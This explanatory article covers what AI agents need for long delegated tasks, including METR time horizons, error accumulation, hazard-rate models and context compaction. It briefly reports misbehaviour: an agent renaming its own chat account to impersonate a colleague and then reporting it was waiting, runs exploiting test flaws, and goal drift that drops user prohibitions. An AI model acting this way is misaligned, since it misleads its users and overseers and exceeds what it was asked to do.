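# Which model capabilities matter for delegating long, multi-step work to AI agents

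## What a long delegated task is and how success is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, where it takes an action, receives the result and then takes another action based on it. People use agents for work that takes many rounds of this loop, such as repairing software, gathering material for a report or running an experiment. They often hand over the whole job and come back later for the result. This kind of work is harder to get right than a single answer because an early mistake can spoil the work that follows, and there may be nobody watching when it happens.

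The model itself only reads and writes text, which it processes as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It cannot open a file or load a web page without the software around it, called the harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as a command line and a browser. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also selects what goes into that text, because a model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window). In addition, the harness stores notes and starts and stops the work. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations.

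Moving a company's website to a new host is an example of a long delegated task. Suppose the owner of a small firm that sells garden furniture asks an agent to move its site to a cheaper host and check that nothing broke. The site has about 300 pages, a contact form and a shop that takes card payments. The agent lists the files on the old server, copies them and the shop's database to the new one, starts the site there under a temporary address and opens a few pages. The product photographs are missing. The agent reads the server's log and finds that the new server distinguishes capital from small letters in file names, which the old one did not. It corrects the links and checks the pages again. Finally, it edits the domain's records so that visitors reach the new server. The same records direct the firm's email, so a careless edit can stop the email even if the website works.

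*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task by an outcome that must hold at the end, conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. For the furniture firm, the outcome is a working site on the new host, and one of the conditions is that every past order must be preserved. The agent may edit the domain's records but may not cancel the old hosting contract, and the budget is one weekend. A run completes the task if the outcome holds at the end. It complies with policy only if the agent also took only permitted actions and kept the conditions true. The paper has a separate category, safe termination, for runs in which the agent stops and hands the matter to a person where the task allows it.

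Most published results are task success rates, meaning the share of runs whose final result passes the task's test. The meaning of a success rate therefore depends on the test. For example, a test that only loads the home page would pass a website migration that lost the firm's email.

### Several kinds of length

A run can be long in loop rounds, tokens, clock time or the number of changes it makes to the outside world, and a run that is long by one measure is often short by another. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to message a colleague named Alex Turner on the company chat to ask where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the damage came from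 the only two changes the agent made to the outside world, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, can pass 20 million tokens even though the individual decisions are simple. In the website job, copying the files may take an hour but only one command, while editing the domain's records takes a second and affects every visitor.

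The length of a run also depends partly on how often the agent fails. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If the agent copies the photographs into the wrong folder four times, the run gets longer but the task is no harder. A log with hundreds of steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent has handled a difficult task.

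A long-horizon task is one whose outcome depends on retaining state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors across many steps, so a step count can't define it. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide up the problems. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By that standard, checking 300 pages for dead links is a short task repeated 300 times, while getting the shop to take payments again after the move may well be a long task.

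### The time horizon

Very different kinds of tasks can be compared by how long they take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to define an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The original suite held 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, are timed as they attempt the tasks. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task length, so successes in one hour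 and four hours give a length of two hours. If a task has no usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the later suite.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR combines a model with a harness, adjusts the combination on a small, separate set of tasks, and runs it six independent times per task (about eight in the 2025 paper), with a limit on tokens and time for each run. A scoring program marks each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and check that the token limit didn't stop the agent.

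The harness, the software used to run an evaluation, somewhat affects the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that when METR switched to a different harness, the estimated time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the five models compared, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 showed a statistically significant difference in scores, so the effect is real for some models but small compared with the other uncertainties.

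The last step fits a curve to the passes and failures of each agent:

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half. If an agent has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1, its chance of success is one in three on a sixteen-hour task and four in five on a two-hour task.

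Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% reliability, the bracketed term is one quarter, so the same agent, with a 50% horizon of eight hours, has an 80% horizon of two hours if β is 1 and only half an hour if β is 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An owner who wants the migration to work four times out of five therefore needs an agent whose 50% horizon is several times the length of the job.

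The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for eight hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with an even chance of success overall may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's measured horizon at the time, that model succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

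Task length is also measured by how long the work takes someone competent who is new to the project. Contractors working on faults in METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. The developer who built the furniture firm's site might move it in an afternoon, while a freelancer who had never seen it might need several days. The freelancer's time is the one to compare with a horizon. The comparison is still loose, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with a clear test of success, and horizons differ widely between fields.

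### The trend and how firm it is

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). For models released from 2023 onward, METR's January 2026 estimate was a faster doubling, every 131 days (interval 107 to 161). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally because the model had completed nearly all the tasks in the suite.

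| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
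| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

By May 2026 METR was marking every measurement above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. A new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is near the fast end of METR's January interval. The new suite contains much longer tasks, and their human times are mostly estimates, so "about a week" is best read as a rough figure.

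Any single horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the result depends so much on which tasks are in the suite. In a research note on its own modelling, METR (2026) excluded the publicly available tasks, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. A handful of machine learning tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and it estimates that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true length.

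The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves, since an easy task suite raises every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

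The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of each task length from the data. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and follows a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

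### The capabilities a long task calls on

A horizon summarizes an agent's performance in one number, but two agents can fail for different reasons. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models. Of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 had only 2 such cases in 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, repeating failed actions and giving up too early are different faults, and a single fix is unlikely to correct both.

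The website job needs several capabilities besides skill with servers, including keeping track of the goal and the state of the work. After a few hundred tool results, the owner's first message may no longer fit in the context window, but the agent still has to follow the instruction to leave the old host running. It also has to remember that it copied the shop's database on Saturday morning, because any order placed on the old site after that is missing from the new one.

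To fix the missing photographs, the agent has to use feedback, which is any information about the quality of the work so far, such as a test result, an error message, a score or a person's comment. An agent that uses the server's log well changes the links instead of copying the photographs again.

The next fault may be less obvious. All 300 pages load, but the contact form's messages haven't reached anyone since the switch. Self-monitoring is the agent's tracking of its own progress and errors, and of whether the task is done or can still be done. Here it means realising that the form may be broken even though the pages load, and sending a test message before declaring the job finished. The agent's confidence also needs to be calibrated. If it reports 90% confidence that nothing broke, the owner can rely on that figure only if such reports turn out right about nine times in ten.

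The agent also has a budget to manage. Its computation uses tokens, and its actions use money and time, such as hosting fees and the hours the shop is closed. On Sunday afternoon, payments are still failing, so budget awareness means estimating whether the repair can be finished before Monday's customers arrive. If it can't, the agent should point the domain back at the old server while there is time to do it properly.

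An agent can't overcome some obstacles through skill alone. For example, the domain may be registered in the name of an employee who left years ago. The agent then has to ask the owner, preferably on Friday rather than at midnight on Sunday. It also has to report on its work at the end, in more detail than "migration complete." A useful report lists the records the agent changed and mentions that it never tried a real card payment, so that somebody can test one before a customer tries to pay.

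## How errors accumulate over many steps

Suppose that moving the furniture firm's website takes 100 actions and that the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If every action has to be right, and one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, the agent completes the move correctly with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37%. In general, an agent with accuracy *p* at each step gets through *n* steps with probability

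$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Long tasks punish small error rates, but for the same reason they reward small improvements. The number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. A test of single questions would barely separate these two agents, although one can work ten times as long as the other. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to explain how scores on short tests can level off while the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps growing exponentially. Halving an agent's error rate roughly doubles that length, but once errors are rare, it raises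 accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point.

The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, whereas the agent in the website job found the broken photograph links and changed them. Suppose it notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors at no cost. Only the remaining errors count, so its effective accuracy at each step is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-r)$$

With *p* at 99% and *r* at 80%, effective accuracy is 99.8%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 82%. An agent that repaired nothing would have to make one-fifth as many mistakes to do as well. Noticing and repairing errors can therefore matter as much as skill at each step. Halving either the number of errors or the share that go unrepaired would raise the 82% to 90%.

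The share *r* depends on both noticing errors and fixing them. An agent that notices 90% of its errors and can fix 90% of those repairs 81% overall. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that an agent can be good at one and poor at the other. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because test results and error messages exposed them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck without such feedback.

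Repairing errors takes tokens and time, and some losses can't be repaired, such as an order that a customer gave up on while the shop was down. An agent may also "fix" steps that were already correct. At 99% accuracy, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so an agent that changes just 1% of its correct steps makes about as many needless changes as it made mistakes. If each of those changes broke something, the agent would do better to repair nothing.

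### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy may also change during a task. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues tested execution (carrying out known steps) separately from planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

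The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families and had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The scoring gave credit for adding the right number to a wrong total, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share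 of errors increased.

Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they got worse when the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its text, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums.

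The effect also appears in long written answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which changing the correctness of a model's earlier statements changed the accuracy of its later ones. Errors across the whole earlier answer had roughly twice the effect of errors in the last ten items. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even when the share of errors stayed the same.

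A wrong value can also carry forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B process a list of records and write down a running count at every step. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one count in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

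Serval's runs also show that error rates can vary greatly between kinds of step. The error rate for counting held steady, but errors in recognising a record that had already appeared rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a 400-step run to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from the design, since only late records could repeat something from 150 or 300 steps earlier. Real tasks also often give an agent more to remember as they go on. The website agent, for example, has far more to remember by Sunday than it did on Friday.

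### What reasoning and newer models change

In the running-total task, self-conditioning disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with versions of Qwen3 that do this, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, had weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever came before. The models also worked on each turn afresh, so their written reasoning rarely used earlier answers.

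Other remedies helped less. Telling models to recheck the running total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but they then ran out of context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but a running total is unusually easy to continue from its last value, and an agent on a task like moving a website can't safely discard the record of its earlier work.

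Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, managed at most six words when they answered directly. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, those results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.8% per word for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for a list 18 times as long.

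It is less clear how much self-conditioning affects working agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They relied on other researchers' notes on the failures, and an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons, such as having no better idea.

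Newer agents usually reason before they act, so they probably copy their own errors less than earlier models that had to answer immediately. They still do worse as steps are added. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for simulated 3D worlds in which events unfold over several stages. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (in Anthropic's Claude Code harness) scored about a fifth as much at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the decline depends on the harness as well as the model. These tasks are specialised, and the scores don't separate copied errors from the difficulty of fitting more stages together.

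### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so it is hard to say what *n* should be. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses minutes of human working time instead. His model gives an agent a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is the same however far it has already got. The success rate then halves with every additional 50% time horizon, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with every half-life:

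$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord reasons that a long task contains many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

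Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two, though he made no formal statistical comparison. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, found that the two kinds of curve ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart using data near the middle.

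The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.322, times its 50% horizon. On METR's original task suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes. METR's published figure was about 25 minutes, as *tdko's shortform* on LessWrong noted at the time.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Source |
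|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | Ord |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | about 25 min | tdko |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min | METR |

The half-life model overestimates the 80% horizon every time, and by more than a factor of three for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested on its larger suite. But METR reads the 80% horizon off a fitted curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten that curve. To see how much this mattered, METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. From a 50% horizon of 9 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, so most of the gap closes. But the occasional failures on very easy tasks are real, and a constant hazard rate doesn't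 account for them.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second number, *k*, which lets the hazard change during the task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

This is the half-life model when *k* is 1, and when *k* is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a *k* significantly below 1, and most were near 0.6. With *k* at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is 21 minutes, much closer to METR's estimate of 25 minutes. The prediction for Opus 4.6 is 1 hour 49 minutes, which is still longer than METR's estimate.

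Very little is known about how long a task agents can complete with very high reliability. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the 99% horizon is two minutes under a constant hazard and seven seconds with *k* at 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's revised one and typically gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord leans towards his revised curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concedes that the data aren't enough to show which curve is right.

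For people, *k* is about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore be more likely to finish a very long task and less likely to finish a very short one. People's advantage on long tasks may come from being better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human results also combine people of different ability, and that alone would make their success rate fall more slowly on long tasks.

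### Is a minute always equally hard?

Measuring hazard in human minutes assumes that each extra minute adds the same difficulty for AI. If an agent succeeds on 97% of two-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts 63% on thirty-minute tasks, because they contain fifteen times as many chances to fail. In METR's data, the success rate barely drops between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty curve is flat.

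Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. They applied it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, with tasks as the questions and models as the students. Tasks that only strong models pass are rated harder than tasks that weak models also pass, and the time a task takes humans also informs its rating. They estimated the shape of the curve relating human time to difficulty from the data.

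Their curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the best version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide at the 50% level. But the 80% horizons of models such as GPT-5 lie in or near the flat stretch of the curve, where a small change in success rate moves the horizon by many minutes. This makes the 25 minutes in the table too imprecise to be a close test of any theory.

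How difficulty changes with task length beyond the existing tasks is an open question. No task in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied takes a person more than about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same pace after that. It could level off again or rise steeply, so an agent's success on day-long tasks is a poor basis for estimating its odds on month-long ones.

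### Tasks that always succeed or always fail

A falling hazard rate may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, but it can also arise when every task has a constant hazard rate and some tasks are harder than others, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all one-hour tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, for an overall success rate of 50%. On two-hour tasks of the same kinds, its chances are 81% and 1%, an average of 41%, while the half-life model predicts 25%. On half-hour tasks, it averages 63%, while the model predicts 71%. The agent does better than predicted on the longer tasks and worse on the shorter ones, even though its hazard rate doesn't fall during any task.

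Repeated runs show that a model tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, even when the tasks take humans about equally long. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at a task near its horizon, six attempts would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. In METR's tests, this happened on roughly two thirds of such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian checked the whole suite, including tasks that are plainly too easy or too hard. If success depended only on the model and the task's human time, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have ended with every run succeeding or every run failing, but 83% did.

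The simple formula is wrong here because it uses the same failure rate for every step. If 99 of the 100 actions in the website job succeed 99.9% of the time, and the last requires a password that nobody at the firm has, average accuracy is 98.9%. The formula then predicts a 33% chance of success, but every run will fail. Neither greater general skill nor a better memory for Saturday's work would prevent this failure. The agent needs the password or another way to prove that the firm owns the domain.

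This also limits what an owner gains by running the agent again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 98% of the time. If instead a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, six attempts produce a success on only about 66% of tasks. Similarly, developers who test agents learn very little from a seventh run on a task that gave six identical results, but may learn a good deal from a run on a new task.

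## Keeping hold of the goal and the state of the work

By Sunday afternoon, the agent moving the furniture firm's website has to remember its goal, constraints such as leaving the old host running, facts such as when the database was copied, and remaining tasks such as repairing the contact form. It also has to remember its own decisions. For example, it corrected the photograph links instead of renaming the files, so if it forgets this and renames the files, it will break the pages again.

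A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. On each call, it has only its parameters, which training fixed, and the text in its context window. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that can also keep information in a live programming session, which holds data and any subagents (additional agents that the first one starts), and in files on disk. Information in either place affects the agent's next action only after the harness or the agent copies it into the context window. For example, a note giving the time of the database copy doesn't help an agent that never opens the note. During a long task, information therefore has to move between these places, and each move can lose or distort part of it.

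### How accuracy changes as the window fills

While its work fits in the context window, the agent has an exact record of it but may use that record badly. Models tend to become less accurate as their input grows, even when the input contains all the relevant information, an effect known as context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites 2025 tests by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85%. Sinha and colleagues' running-total test showed the same effect.

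Newer models are much better at finding information in long inputs. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a model has to find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. But the question in such a test identifies what to look for. When the website agent sees an order dated Saturday evening, it has to realise without such a question that the time of the database copy matters.

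### What compaction keeps and loses

Even a large context window eventually fills up, and context rot is a reason to act earlier. According to *Slipstream*, agent systems usually start compaction, replacing older parts of the record with a summary, well before the window is full. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) defines the process as a rule that the harness applies after every step:

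$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar{z}_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| \le B \\ C(\bar{z}_{t+1}; B) & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| > B \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{z}_{t+1}$ is the agent's existing context plus its latest action and the result, *B* is the permitted length, and *C* is the method that shortens the text. The shortened text becomes the only history the agent has, and the next compaction starts from it. A detail that one summary omits is missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it again elsewhere. If each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping a detail, the detail would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions.

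Repeated summarizing can also change a detail without dropping it. Suppose the owner wrote, "Leave the old host running until I have checked the orders." The first summary shortens this to "keep old host until orders are checked", which no longer specifies who does the checking. A second summary, made from the first, lists "check orders, then close old host" among the remaining tasks. Each summary is a fair shortening of the text before it, but the agent now plans to close the old host without waiting for the owner to check the orders.

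Goal drift is a gradual change in what an agent is working towards. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) describes how a goal becomes less accurate as a harness repeatedly summarises it, and calls this the most common reason agents do things their users didn't ask for. That ranking is an engineer's judgement from practice and isn't based on counts.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. Compaction tended to keep information that the agent could have reread from disk, and it dropped some rules that the agent had no way to recover. The opposite would be safer for someone delegating work. If the website agent forgets which pages to copy, it can list the files on the server, but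 no file on either server records that the owner wants to keep the old account. An agent that has lost a prohibition also has no reason to look for it. Tests that put all their requirements in files could easily miss this weakness.

The harness has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about the rest of the session. Some harnesses instead keep, shorten or drop each entry by a fixed rule based on its type and position. A rule that always kept the user's messages would preserve the owner's instruction word for word, but might discard the log entry that explained the missing photographs.

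Harnesses also differ in how much information they give the agent about compaction. One harness, Pi, begins the new context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Without such a notice, an agent may mistake the summary for the complete record and assume that anything missing from it never happened. Storing the full record doesn't solve this by itself. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that an agent that went back to the full history would have to compact it again for every query. In practice, the agent works from the shortened version, so its decisions may contradict the original conversation.

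Compaction can improve results even when an agent has room left in its context window. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared data-analysis agents with and without it. On the DataClaw test, compaction raised GPT-5.4's score by 6.4 points, with gains at every task length. On HDR, another test, a GLM model gained 7.1 points on tasks where its full record had overflowed the context window and 0.9 points on the rest. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

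Weaker agents were more likely to get stuck. In a group that tended to stop early, compaction raised the share of runs that became long and repetitive from 11% to 23%. An agent may well repeat a failed attempt if its summary leaves out the failure. Compaction also multiplied the number of model calls by 1.7 to 3.1.

### Notes outside the model

A file on disk stays the same when the harness compacts the context, so many harnesses keep the plan and the state of the work in files. In a simple design Osmani describes, the agent starts afresh for each item on a task list. The harness picks the next unfinished item, gives it to the agent with any saved notes, runs tests, adds the outcome to a progress file and updates the list. In Anthropic's version, one agent first turns the request into a list of features, and the harness then repeatedly starts a coding agent to work on one feature at a time.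 Anthropic found that summaries weren't enough for very long jobs, so for those its harness discards the whole context and rebuilds it from a structured handoff file.

For the website job, the handoff file could contain the owner's original message in full, a list of the records the agent has changed, and the time of the database copy. Quoting the message exactly keeps repeated summaries from changing its wording.

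But the agent has to recognise that a fact is worth recording when it first sees it, and later open the right note when it needs it. *Slipstream* warns that retrieval can fail when the stored fragments are noisy or similar. An agent with notes on both the trial and final copies of the database could easily pick the time of the wrong one. Notes also go out of date. The note "Contact form works" may have been true on Friday but false after the switch to the new server.

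The benefit of searching files also depends on the model. Karten and colleagues stored long inputs in a file that models could search with code. On one test with 128,000-token inputs, GLM-5.2 scored 0.70 with this setup and 0.42 in another harness, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.90 and 0.92.

### Vending-Bench

An agent can lose track of events even when it has plenty of room for notes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and collect cash, while a subagent did physical work such as moving goods from storage to the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

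At each step, the model received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of the record, and older messages dropped out without a summary. To compensate, agents could use a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database searchable by meaning. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and, for comparison, had one person do the same task for five hours.

| Agent | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day the 30,000 tokens filled |
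|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end (day 67) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more than twice as much as the person, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs.

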